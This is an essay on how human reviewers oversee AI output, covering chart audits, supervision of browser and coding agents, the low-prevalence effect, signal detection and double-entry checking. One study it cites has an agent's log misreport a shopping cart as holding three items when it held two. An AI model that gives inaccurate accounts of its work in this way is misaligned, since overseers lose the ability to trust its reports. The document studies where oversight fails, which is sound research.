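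Dekker went further in a 2004 paper with Hollnagel, calling complacency a folk concept, a label that people mistake for an explanation. If an investigator says that an operator missed a warning because of complacency, and the only evidence of complacency is the missed warning, nothing could refute the claim. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that researchers define and measure concepts of this kind and test predictions about them. Experiments support this reply. The 1993 study predicted in advance who would miss more, and the study with the radar screen shows that such a prediction can fail. Dekker's charge has more force against incident reports. A hospital that finds a wrong drug in a signed note and records "complacency" as the cause has not learned why the reviewer missed it. It would learn more by asking what else the reviewer was doing and whether the source was at hand.

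The argument from rational sampling can justify auditing fewer charts, but it is a much weaker justification for reading the sampled charts carelessly. If a manager cuts the sampling rate from 20% to 5% because the software has improved, and the auditor then skims the 5% for the same reason, the clinic counts the software's reliability twice. The audit is also meant to find out whether the software is still reliable, so the auditor can't assume that it is.

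### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In the flight studies, people supervised simple routines. In the 2022 working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua asked whether the quality of AI advice changes how hard professionals work. The paper starts with a model in which a recruiter chooses whether to follow the AI's recommendation or investigate the candidate. Investigating always gives the right answer but takes effort, valued at C. A right decision is worth 1, so investigating yields 1 − C, while following yields the probability that the AI is right. The recruiter investigates only when that probability is below 1 − C.

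Suppose C = 0.1. If the AI is 85% likely to be right, the recruiter investigates and makes no mistakes. If it is 95% likely to be right, the recruiter follows it and is wrong 5% of the time. The better AI leads to worse decisions, but the recruiter is better off, because following it yields 0.95 and investigating would yield only 0.9. This is another example of rational sampling, and it is a problem for an employer because the person who saves the effort may not be the person who is harmed by the mistake.

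Dell'Acqua then hired 181 recruiters to judge 44 job applications each. They had to pick out the candidates with strong mathematical ability, which Dell'Acqua knew from their scores in an international skills survey. Each recruiter had either no AI or AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. Those with AI knew roughly how accurate it was. The recruiters practised on the first 12 applications, with feedback, and the main analysis covers the other 32.

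Recruiters without AI spent about 20 seconds on each application. Those with the 75% AI spent about 10 seconds more, while those with the 85% AI spent about the same time as those with none. The paper's title is a little misleading because it suggests that the better AI made people less attentive, but there was no measurable drop in the time they spent. The worse AI made people take longer, though the extra time fell from 12 seconds in the first half of the main task to 8 in the second.

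Recruiters also followed the 85%-accurate AI on about 74% of applications and the 75%-accurate AI on only about 53%. The second figure is odd because, combined with the accuracy results, it would mean that recruiters overruled roughly 95% of the weaker AI's mistakes. That is unlikely for people who were right only 72% of the time on their own. The difference in time spent is better evidence that their effort changed.

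The evidence on accuracy is weak. Recruiters made the right choice 72.3% of the time without AI, about 74.4% with the 85% AI and about 75.4% with the 75% AI. Chance could easily produce the one-point difference between the two AI groups (p = 0.5). The evidence that recruiters did better with the weaker AI is stronger on a ten-point score that also took account of their confidence, but the p-value there was still 0.05 to 0.06. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, the HBS AI Institute's retrospective on the study, calls the results "clear and striking", which is too strong for differences this uncertain.

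Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the employer would have done better to use the AI alone. Recruiters who used the AI that was 85% accurate were right only about 74% of the time. He also notes that the two groups read different descriptions of their AI, which said it had performed "very well" or "well" and had made "a few" or "some" mistakes. Nobody can tell which of these words mattered. Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more hopeful about the results for time and effort.

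His criticism applies less to chart audits, because an auditor who makes the effort can usually look up the right answer in the source. A recruiter has to guess at mathematical ability from a CV, and extra effort helps little. Reduced effort therefore does more damage in an audit.

Buying worse software to keep staff alert can let more errors through when they audit only a sample. At the clinic with 2,000 charts a week and a 5% audit, if the software gets 1% of charts wrong and auditors catch 40% of the errors in the charts they check, 19.6 wrong charts a week go undetected. If worse software got 2% wrong but kept auditors alert enough to catch 90%, 38.2 would go undetected, because nobody opens the other 95% of charts. If staff reviewed every chart with the same catch rates, 12 would go undetected with the better software and only 4 with the worse. However, no experiment has shown anything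 close to such a rise in alertness.

### Supervising AI agents

The user of an AI agent, a program that carries out a task of many steps by itself, has much the same job as the people at the simulator. The user has other things to do while the agent runs, and the agent usually succeeds. Studies of how people oversee agents are recent and small. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes most research on overseeing AI for being either conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks, and the same criticism applies to most of the evidence here.

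In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had 12 employees of a large technology company supervise an agent that used a web browser. The participants ran three tasks at the same time, and most said they would want to do other work while the agent ran. Of the 31 attempts the researchers could score, 16 ended with a wrong result. In one, the participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items as added to a shopping cart, but the cart held two. An auditor who checks an AI-written summary against the same software's list of what it extracted could make the same mistake, because only the original document shows whether the list is correct.

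The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people who tried it found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident than people using the old display that the agent was right. In an intermediate study, participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. A tidy account of how software reached a diagnosis code could similarly reassure a coder even when the code is wrong.

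*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of where checking fails. In the study, 36 people wrote short programs with a coding agent. Some of the agent's programs passed the automatic tests despite a hidden defect, and the instructions had warned that those tests covered only basic functions. In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a member's charges, but it ignored refunds. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen the problem, because the total should have been zero.

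Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. Most failures happened despite some effort to check, since participants went beyond the compulsory tests in 65 of the 71 cases. But they checked something specific to the task in only 40 cases, and produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35. They recognised the defect in 30 of those 35 cases and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects that came to light in other ways. A chart auditor can go wrong at the same points, by rereading the note for sense instead of opening the source, checking the medication when the error is in the allergies, or having both dates on the screen and not noticing that they differ.

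People were usually confident even when they had missed a defect, rating their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of those cases. Time was a better guide. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Eye-movement measures did not reliably separate the two. A clinic that asks auditors how sure they are will therefore learn little about whether they missed errors. Very short review times may be more informative, although some of the difference in time comes from fixing the defect.

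Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at how people did after the agent had failed visibly. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when one correct program came in between. This is a hint at most, because the second figure comes from only six people, and participants overall did no better after a visible failure than before one. It fits the 1993 simulator result, in which people watched more closely if the automation kept changing between good and bad. An auditor who has just found a serious error may read the next chart carefully and then relax after a few clean ones.

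Hidden defects were also far more common in this study than errors are in most charts, since a third of the tasks had one. People fixed 28% of them in the first half and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their earlier programs performed. Staff who audit charts seldom get such feedback about the errors they missed.

Experienced developers also take shortcuts when they check an AI agent's work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Other people have taken fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. An auditor who judges AI-written notes by their fluency will also approve notes that are fluent but wrong.

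Telling reviewers that a machine produced the work may not help much. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), software engineers reviewed code while a device tracked their eyes. They looked longer at code labeled as AI-written, and some changed their approach, such as by concentrating on its logic, but their reviews were no more thorough. If chart auditors react the same way, an "AI-drafted" label will make each audit longer without making it more thorough.

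## Why rare errors are missed more often

Even an auditor with no other duties may miss a larger share of errors as the software makes fewer of them. People searching for a target are more likely to miss it when it appears rarely, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to find a tool among overlapping, half-transparent objects in images similar to luggage X-rays. According to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

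The volunteers could look at each image for as long as they liked, as an auditor can with a chart.

### Items that almost never appear

Targets that appear in much less than 1% of images are hard to study in a laboratory, because a volunteer would have to search thousands of images to see a handful. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) used data from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for 78 kinds of forbidden object in simulated luggage X-rays. The data covered about 200 million searches, according to *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, a summary from the Association for Psychological Science. Players found 92% of the objects that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Detection closely followed the logarithm of frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered the detection rate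 by roughly the same number of percentage points.

Players missed rare kinds of forbidden objects more often than common ones, even though they met forbidden objects of some kind all the time. An auditor who corrects a wrong date every day could therefore still be poor at noticing a missing allergy. Suppose staff read all 2,000 of a clinic's weekly charts and miss errors at the same rates as the players. If 1% of the charts have a wrong date, staff would miss about 1.6 of the 20 errors. If 0.1% omit a patient's allergy, staff would miss about 1.5 of the two errors.

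Players of a phone game have little at stake, so these figures only illustrate the danger. Based on them, though, the earlier estimate for rare, severe errors may be too optimistic. If auditors catch 27% of dangerous errors instead of 40%, they would have to check about 22,000 charts, not 15,000, for a 95% chance of catching one.

### Radiologists and cytologists

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 100 mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital over nine months. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the mammograms in the workload showed cancer. Later, six of the radiologists read the same 100 cases in a single session. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in routine work and 12% in the session. In the session, all six readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers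 missed in routine work, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

The two readings differed in more than prevalence. In the session, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, if anything. However, a quiet session set aside for reading might help people find more, whatever the prevalence. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* suggests that rarity may account for half the errors in screening, but that is a guess based largely on this one study.

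Cytologists, who examine Pap smears, also miss a larger share of abnormal images when those images are rare. A group in Boston missed 17% of abnormal images when half the images were abnormal and 30% when only a few percent were. In South Wales the figures were 27% and 42%. The review *Visual Search* (2023) also lists airport security officers and fingerprint examiners among the experts who miss more when targets are rare.

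Some studies of medical images have found no effect of rarity. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, even novices did not miss more of the rare lesions, perhaps because the task was easy. Gur and colleagues found in 2003 that prevalence made little difference to radiologists' performance, but they measured how well readers could separate abnormal images from normal ones across all thresholds. If readers become more reluctant to report an abnormality, misses can rise steeply without any change in that measure.

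### Stopping sooner and demanding more evidence

Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, attribute the effect to two changes in behaviour. When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and demand more evidence before they call something a target. An auditor who stops early might read the discharge summary but never reach the pathology report that contradicts the AI's entry. Even after reading both documents, an auditor might see that the dates differ by two weeks and accept the entry as close enough, because they demand more evidence before calling it an error.

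In some tasks, eye-tracking work supports the explanation that people miss rare targets because they stop searching too soon. Kunar, Watson and colleagues, in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, cite an experiment in which most misses occurred because people stopped before their eyes had reached the target. For moving displays, *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* favours the explanation that people need more evidence to identify something as a target when targets are rare.

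Signal detection theory describes the second change exactly. Suppose an auditor compares each entry with its source and forms an impression of how suspicious it looks, which we can write as a score. Correct entries score −1 on average and wrong entries +1, and each set of scores follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is called discriminability, or d′, and here it is 2. Discriminability depends on how clear the evidence is and how well the auditor can read it.

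The auditor flags every entry that scores above a cut-off called the criterion. A flag on a wrong entry is a hit, so the hit rate is reviewer sensitivity, though psychologists often use "sensitivity" for d′. With a neutral criterion of 0, halfway between the average scores of correct and wrong entries, the auditor flags 84% of wrong entries and 16% of correct ones. If the auditor becomes more reluctant to flag and raises the criterion by 1, hits fall to 50% and false alarms to 2%, even though the auditor is just as able to tell wrong entries from correct ones.

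The results in Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007) fit this account closely. People who looked for tools among other objects missed 10% of them when half the displays held one, 19% when one in ten did, and 31% when one in fifty did. Their false alarm rate fell from 0.70% to 0.22% and then 0.06%. Those averages imply a d′ of about 3.7 at all three frequencies, so a stricter criterion can explain the whole change.

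In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They also found that people adopted a much stricter criterion for reporting a target when targets were rare, while d′, a measure of how well people distinguish targets from non-targets, showed no reliable change. Small studies reported the largest shifts in criterion, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

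A criterion shift explains the mammogram study's results less well. The radiologists' false-alarm rate fell from 27% in the session to 20% in routine work. With a constant d′, a criterion shift of that size would have raised misses from 12% to about 17%, well short of the 30% observed. Early stopping or the difference in setting could explain the rest. So could chance, because the false-alarm rate in routine work comes from only 50 normal mammograms.

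### The best criterion

A stricter criterion can be the right response to rarity. Let p be the share of entries that are wrong, M the cost of missing an error and F the cost of a false alarm. Before the auditor looks, the odds that an entry is wrong are p/(1 − p). An entry with score x is e^(d′x) times as likely to be wrong as those odds suggest, so the odds become e^(d′x) × p/(1 − p). Flagging is worthwhile when these odds multiplied by M exceed F. The best criterion c is the score at which the two sides are equal:

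c = (1/d′) × ln[((1 − p)/p) × (F/M)]

The table shows the results for a d′ of 2.

| Entries that are wrong | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Best criterion | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 1 | 1.1 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 1 | 2.3 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 10 | 1.1 | 44% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 100 | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 1.2 | 44% | 1.6% |

When 1% of entries are wrong, an auditor who treats misses and false alarms as equally bad should let 90% of errors through. That would be absurd in most audits, where a false alarm takes a few minutes to check against the source and a miss can harm a patient. If a false alarm takes four minutes to clear up and a missed error creates 200 minutes of work, a miss is 50 times as bad, and the best criterion catches 74% of errors. But the last two rows show that as software improves, even a cautious auditor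 has reason to require stronger evidence before flagging an entry. If errors become ten times rarer and the consequences of each mistake stay the same, the best hit rate falls from 84% to 44%.

The consequences that matter to the auditor may also differ from those that matter to the patient. An auditor who has to defend each flag to a busy doctor, and who never hears about missed errors, has good reason to flag a record only when the evidence of an error is strong.

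Auditors miss fewer rare errors when the evidence of an error is clear. At a prevalence of 1%, an auditor who treats misses and false alarms as equally bad can catch 80% of errors if d′, the measure of how well errors can be distinguished from correct entries, is 4, but only 10% if it is 2. An auditor with a strict criterion should therefore be less likely to miss a dose recorded as 50 mg when the source says 15 mg than a doubtful diagnosis code. The auditor can still miss the wrong dose by stopping before reaching it.

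### Hasty responses or failures to see

Fleck and Mitroff suspected that many people had seen the tool but pressed "absent" out of habit. They gave half of their 20 participants a key to reverse their previous answer. Before corrections, this group missed 8%, 19% and 27% of tools as they became rarer, much like the group without the key. After corrections, it missed 4%, 10% and 10%, a rise that was not statistically significant. Participants without the key also slowed down just after a miss, although nobody had told them about it, which suggests that they sometimes knew they had made a mistake.

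The experiment had only ten people in each group, so it could easily have failed to detect a real effect, and the corrected miss rate still more than doubled. In later experiments that Kunar and colleagues review, a correction key reduced misses, but the low-prevalence effect remained. The effect also persisted when people had to wait before answering. Hasty key presses therefore explain some of the misses, at least in fast tasks, but not all.

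Fleck and Mitroff's participants took less than three seconds per display, and the researchers doubted that their explanation applied to radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. Most chart audits take even longer. The explanation fits better when a coder approves one suggested code after another with a single click. Letting the coder easily reopen the last item might then catch some of the missed errors.

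Most attempts to remove the effect have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven changes Wolfe and others tried, only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also raised false alarms. Changing the instructions has looked more promising. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* describes three experiments, each with about 40 adults, on "similarity search", in which participants pick out the item most like the target in every display, whether or not a target is there. People given ordinary instructions missed many more of the rare targets, but the researchers could not detect the effect in those who used similarity search.

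The instruction gives people something to find every time, so they can't get into the habit of answering "nothing here". An auditor could do something similar by naming the least well supported entry in each chart. However, *Visual Search* notes that someone must still decide which of the chosen items are real targets. In 1,000 charts with ten errors, auditors would name 1,000 entries, of which at least 990 would be correct. They could again start to require too much evidence before changing an entry, but they would at least have looked for a weak point in every chart.

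### Feedback, and the lack of tests with text

Rarity may affect auditors less because they seldom learn what they missed. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in criterion when experimenters told participants after each search whether they were right. Such feedback reminds people how rare the targets are.

Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, compared people who searched with and without feedback. They looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in either 80% or 20% of displays. The 106 people who received feedback missed more targets when they were rare. The 98 people without feedback showed no reliable rise in misses, but they raised more false alarms. Cox suggests they thought they must be missing some targets and began to accept weaker evidence. Similarly, an auditor who finds few real errors might start flagging harmless differences in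 wording, which would raise the measured error rate although the software had not changed.

Audits may be unsafe even without feedback. A target in 20% of displays is far more common than an error in most AI-processed records. Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback and still found a strong effect of rarity when targets appeared in 2% of displays. The radiologists in routine work seldom learn promptly about a miss, and they missed 30% of the cancers.

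Few experiments appear to vary how often errors occur in text, medical codes or proofreading. Caruso and colleagues' analysis covers only visual search, and the task closest to reading text is searching for single letters. In *Normal blindness*, Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe (2022) argue that people overlook typos for the same reasons that they overlook a target in an image, but they do not measure what happens when typos become rarer.

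Matching tasks may be a better guide, since an auditor also compares two things and decides whether they agree. Fingerprint examiners miss rare cases more often, but people comparing photographs of unfamiliar faces did so only when they received feedback. Chart auditors therefore probably miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, but nobody yet knows how much larger.

### Better software and the errors that remain

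As AI improves, checkers become more likely to miss each remaining error, but the total number of missed errors can still fall. The table applies the miss rates from the 2005 luggage experiment to the clinic with 2,000 charts a week. The last row uses the 73% miss rate for the rarest objects in the phone game, and none of the rates comes from studies of medical charts.

| Charts that are wrong | Wrong charts a week | Errors missed on review | Escaped errors, full review | Escaped errors, 5% audit | Error rate the audit measures |
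|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 16% | 32 | 192 | 8.4% |
| 1% | 20 | 30% | 6 | 19.3 | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 73% | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.03% |

Under full review, cutting the error rate from 10% to 1% reduces escaped errors from 32 to 6. About three would have escaped if reviewers had stayed as good as before, so their decline offsets part of the gain. It could offset the whole gain only if the software improved slightly and reviewers became much worse. The luggage experiment gives no reason to expect such a large decline, because the miss rate there slightly less than doubled when targets became ten times rarer. If reviewers initially miss 30% of errors, software that removes more than 70% of errors leaves fewer escaped errors than before, even if reviewers then catch nothing.

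A 5% audit leaves most errors in charts that nobody opens, so weaker reviewing mainly makes the measured error rate less accurate. Between the first and last rows, the true error rate falls a hundredfold, but the measured rate falls about 300-fold. A manager who watches only the audit would think the software had improved about three times as much as it had.

Dividing the measured error rate by reviewer sensitivity corrects for missed errors only if the clinic measures sensitivity at a realistic error rate. Suppose it tests its auditors on a training set in which half the charts are wrong, and they catch 88% of the errors, as the radiologists did in their session. If they catch only 70% in routine work, a true error rate of 1% will produce a measured rate of 0.7%, which the clinic will correct to only 0.8%.

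Rarity is only one reason the remaining errors are harder to catch. Better software is likely to eliminate the blatant mistakes first and leave the plausible ones, which lowers d′. If d′ falls from 2 to 1, an auditor with a neutral criterion catches 69% of errors instead of 84%, and false alarms nearly double to 31%. People who rescreen Pap smears face both problems, since an earlier reader has already removed most of the obvious abnormalities. Renshaw and colleagues report a trial in which human rescreeners missed 73% of abnormal slides and caught none of those with more serious abnormalities.

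Software that highlights doubtful entries can make some errors easier to find. In Kunar and colleagues' laboratory experiments, volunteers missed fewer rare cancers when a computer prompt marked them correctly, but missed a large proportion of them when the prompt was wrong. Highlights may therefore help auditors least with the errors the software makes confidently.

Auditors would face a sudden fault with habits formed over months of clean charts. *Visual Search* describes an experiment in which how readily people decided that a target was present depended more on how often they had recently encountered one than on what they were told about its frequency. If an update raises the error rate from 0.1% to 10% overnight, auditors may need to find several of the new errors before they start reading closely enough to catch most of them. A warning that the software has changed might shorten that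 delay, but the experiment suggests that some delay would remain.

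## Comparing an entry with its source versus entering it again

The way auditors check an entry also affects how many errors they catch. Suppose the AI has recorded a cancer patient's date of diagnosis as 12 March. In visual checking, the auditor compares that date with the pathology report. In re-entry, the auditor reads the report and types in a date without seeing the AI's, and software compares the two. Re-entry is an old safeguard, which data clerks who type a form twice call double entry and researchers who pull facts from documents call independent dual abstraction.

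A tired or trusting auditor can finish a visual check with a glance and a click, but in re-entry a date field stays empty until the auditor finds a date in the source. Re-entry should also reduce the effect of errors being rare, because the auditor must enter an answer for every field and the software flags each mismatch, however reluctant the auditor might be to call it an error. It should help with omissions too. An empty allergy field is easy to pass over in a visual check, but the auditor has to look for allergies to fill it in.

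### Students checking typed data

Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 students to one of three ways of typing up 30 data sheets. Some typed each sheet once, some typed it once and compared the result with the sheet by eye, and some typed it twice so that the computer could flag differences. Visual checking left about thirty times as many errors as double entry and was not significantly better than not checking. The errors seriously distorted the statistics. For example, 66% of the visual checkers got a wrong value for coefficient alpha, which measures how consistently a questionnaire's items measure the same thing.

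The visual checkers seem to have been checking their own typing, whereas a chart auditor checks someone else's work. Johnson, Verenikina and colleagues, in *Double Entry and Read Aloud Identify More Errors than Visual Checking*, came closer to an audit by giving 38 students data that the researchers had already typed and seeded with errors. Out of 680 entries, double entry left an average of 0.5 wrong and visual checking left 12.4. The ratio is about 25 because double entry left almost no errors, and the visual checkers' data was still 98% correct.

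Later experiments at the same university make the size of the gap uncertain. In *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2015), visual checking left only 2.4 times as many errors as double entry, and double entry took 45% longer. *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods* (Barchard, Freeman and colleagues, 2019) reports the largest experiment, with 412 students, in which double entry was again substantially more accurate than the alternatives.

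One alternative is to read the data aloud. In the experiment by Johnson and colleagues, the seven students who had a partner read the source to them did almost as well as those using double entry. In the 2015 experiment, however, partner reading was the worst of four methods, with 4.7 times as many errors as double entry. Students who read the source aloud to themselves left twice as many errors as double entry. Speaking a value makes the checker read it, but reading aloud may fall short because the checker still has to notice that the entry is different.

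*Full speed ahead* (Angosta, Ebmeyer and colleagues, 2016) found only a weak correlation between how long 154 students spent checking and how many correct entries they ended up with (r = 0.14, not statistically significant). Many students had made no mistakes, which makes a correlation harder to detect. The least accurate students had spent very little time checking, so a very quick check was a warning sign, as in the study of people using a coding agent.

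Double entry can fail when someone resolves a mismatch. Barchard and colleagues found that whenever students using double entry left an error, they had made the two entries match, sometimes introducing a new error. An auditor who types 26 March and then learns that the AI has 12 March could make the same mistake by assuming the AI is right and changing the answer without reopening the report. The researchers suggest that a different person could correct the mismatches. Having the software keep the auditor's original answer would also help.

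### Rare errors in a transplant registry

The students in these experiments worked in a quiet room from legible sheets, and most of the experiments included many planted errors. Kawado, Hinotsu and colleagues (2003), in *A comparison of error detection rates*, by contrast tested operators on 560 real forms from Japan's kidney transplant registry. The first round of typing produced 358 errors in 104,720 fields, or about one in 290. Operators then checked the data by double entry or by reading aloud, in which one operator read out the typed data and another compared it with the form. The table shows the share of errors they caught, depending on whether the checker had also typed the data.

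| Method | Different operator | Same operator |
|---|---|---|
| Double entry | 88.3% | 69.0% |
| Reading aloud | 59.5% | 39.9% |

These percentages are values of s, reviewer sensitivity, for rare, naturally occurring errors. With a different operator, reading aloud left about three and a half times as many errors as double entry. Double entry took 74.8 hours and reading aloud took 57.9. If both methods divided their hours between the two kinds of operator in the same proportion, double entry by a different operator took 29% longer than reading aloud but caught 48% more errors, or about 15% more per hour.

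Even so, double entry missed 12% of the errors. If the operators' mistakes had been unrelated, the second operator would have made an error in the same field about once in 290 times, and double entry would have caught over 99%. Both operators probably misread some of the same fields, for example because a digit was unclear, and they may have left some errors in place when they settled mismatches. An operator who retyped their own forms missed 31%, presumably because people tend to misread the same thing in the same way. Running the same AI model twice on a chart and comparing the answers could have a similar weakness.

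### Checking together and checking apart

A second checker may not give an independent opinion. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs for 32 minutes to identify misrouted trains. Pairs whose members checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. People also did better when they only had to match two pieces of information than when they had to analyse and combine them. Interruptions made no detectable difference. Comparing a dose with a transcript is a matching task, but deciding whether a long note supports a diagnosis code requires analysis, so auditors will probably find the code harder to check.

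Hospitals have long double-checked medicines, but the evidence that this works is mixed, according to *Checking, checks, second checks, double checks and independent checks*, an article by the safety consultancy Human Reliability. The company used an AI model to summarise some of the research and had to remove an invented reference from an earlier version, so its summaries warrant some caution. It reports that a 2020 systematic review found too little evidence to conclude that double-checking reduces errors in giving medicines. In a 2021 study of children in hospital, nurses followed the rules on mandatory double checks more than 90% of the time, but only 1% of doses received a truly independent check. Mandatory checks were not significantly associated with errors. Errors were slightly less common when nurses chose to double-check a medicine that didn't require it, perhaps because the nurses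 had a reason to look closely.

The article also describes weak checks. Some nurses spoke of a "goldfish check", in which a colleague glances at a bag of saline from across the room and can confirm little more than that it contains no goldfish. A more common problem is the primed check, where one nurse asks another, "Can you check this is morphine 5mg?" The question contains the answer, so the second nurse only has to agree. An auditor checking an AI-filled field is in much the same position, because the proposed value is on the screen before the auditor has read the source.

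### People verifying AI extractions

Finding a fact in a long document is harder than copying a form, and having two people do it independently seems to help less. Saldanha, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction*, cite an earlier comparison of two ways of extracting data from research papers. Having one person extract the data and a second verify it led to about 20% more errors than having two people extract it independently and settle their differences. Independent extraction took about 50% longer. The comparison involved only four people and one topic, but a 20% difference is much smaller than the thirtyfold difference in Barchard and Pace's experiment. Two people can easily misinterpret a difficult passage in the same way, and comparing their answers then won't reveal the error.

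The largest recent study of AI extraction, *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025), compared human-only extraction with AI extraction checked by a verifier who saw the AI's answer first. It covered 9,341 data items from 63 studies in six reviews of medical research. Verified AI extraction was right 91.0% of the time and human-only extraction 89.0%. Major errors were about equally common, at 2.5% and 2.7%, and the AI saved a median of 41 minutes per study. The study used 2023 and 2024 versions of Claude, so current models would probably do better.

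The result supports using AI for a first draft, but it is weaker evidence for the value of the human check. The main comparison is between two complete workflows, so it doesn't separate the verifier's contribution from what the model had already got right. Of the items the verified workflow entered, 99.2% were correct, but it found only 89.4% of the items it should have. Omissions were the most frequent error in both workflows. A verifier who went through the AI's completed fields would have found very little wrong and could still have missed most of the errors, which were mainly items the AI had left out.

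Trial coordinators, who organise clinical trials at hospitals, also reported working faster from an AI draft. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026) asked 13 coordinators to extract information from trial protocols, the long documents that set out how a trial will run. Each coordinator filled in a blank spreadsheet for one task and corrected an AI-completed one for the other. They reported finishing the AI-assisted task at least 40% faster and finding it less demanding. The researchers, who work for the company that developed the system, also describe the assisted extraction as more accurate. The AI scored only about 70% alone, so the coordinators weren't looking for rare errors.

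The same study shows how easily a visual check can overstate an AI's accuracy. To build its answer key, the company had a language model choose or combine the best of three candidate answers for each item, one written by a person and two by other models. Two experts then reviewed 24 randomly chosen items and agreed with the model's decision on all of them. By the rule of three, the error rate could still be as high as about 12%, even if the experts missed no errors. They may have missed some, because they were checking an answer the model had already given.

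*Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* cautions that most evaluations in this area have used one model, a small set of papers or a single run, and that several have let language models grade their own output.

### Errors that the AI caught

Human answers are an imperfect standard for judging AI. In *AI-Assisted Clinical Data Abstraction From Electronic Health Records*, Schwartz, Anderson and colleagues (2026) had two people independently abstract pain and improvement scores from the notes of 26 patients with osteoarthritis, without seeing the AI's output. The two then resolved their differences by discussion. Microsoft Copilot gave the same value for 121 of 130 scores. The other nine were close, and Copilot invented nothing. It also found a pain score that both people had missed, in an unusual place in a follow-up note.

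This study shows that an independent reading of the notes can catch missing information, though it doesn't test how well people verify AI. The AI found the missing score because it went back to the notes. It might not have looked there if someone had asked it only whether the people's completed entries were right. Similarly, an auditor who works through an AI's completed entries might miss information the AI left out.

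*Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model* (Bianchi, 2025) compared the research tool Elicit with human extraction. Elicit gave more information in 29.3% of cases and conflicting information in 4.3%. Some of the additions may have been facts that people had overlooked, and others details they had reasonably left out. For the effects of treatments, 95% of Elicit's answers only partly matched the human ones. The reference standard in Gartlehner and colleagues' study was also partly human work. The study's preprint, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, calls this standard "enhanced human data extraction".

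### The cost of doing the work twice

Re-entering every chart would use up the time AI was meant to save. In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, people took an average of 36 minutes to extract data from a research paper. ChatGPT took 27 seconds, and a person then spent 13 minutes reviewing its work. If charts took as long, the clinic with 2,000 charts a week would need 1,200 hours to re-enter them all, the same as without AI. Visually checking every chart would take about 433 hours.

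Re-entry is practical in a sample audit. If the clinic re-enters only 5% of its charts, the work takes 60 hours a week, or 5% of the original workload. Deciding how to use a fixed number of audit hours is harder. Auditors can check 100 charts visually in 22 hours, but they could re-enter only 36 in the same time.

The transplant registry's figures allow a rough comparison of the two methods. If 1% of charts are wrong and auditors catch 59.5% of errors by visual checking, they will correct 0.6 charts a week. If they catch 88.3% by re-entry, they will correct only 0.3, because they get through far fewer charts. With these times, re-entry corrects more errors only if visual checkers catch fewer than 32% of them. Double entry caught more errors per hour in the registry because retyping a form takes little longer than comparing it with its source. In a long chart, most of the work is finding the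 fact, and auditors can skip much of that work when they visually check an AI's entry.

The case for re-entry is stronger when the clinic wants to measure the error rate. If the true rate is 1%, visual checkers with these catch rates would report about 0.6%, and auditors who re-enter the data would report about 0.9%. Re-entry covers a smaller sample, so its estimate for any one week is less precise, but the clinic can pool several weeks. A clinic could also check most of its sample visually and re-enter a few charts to estimate how many errors the visual checks miss.

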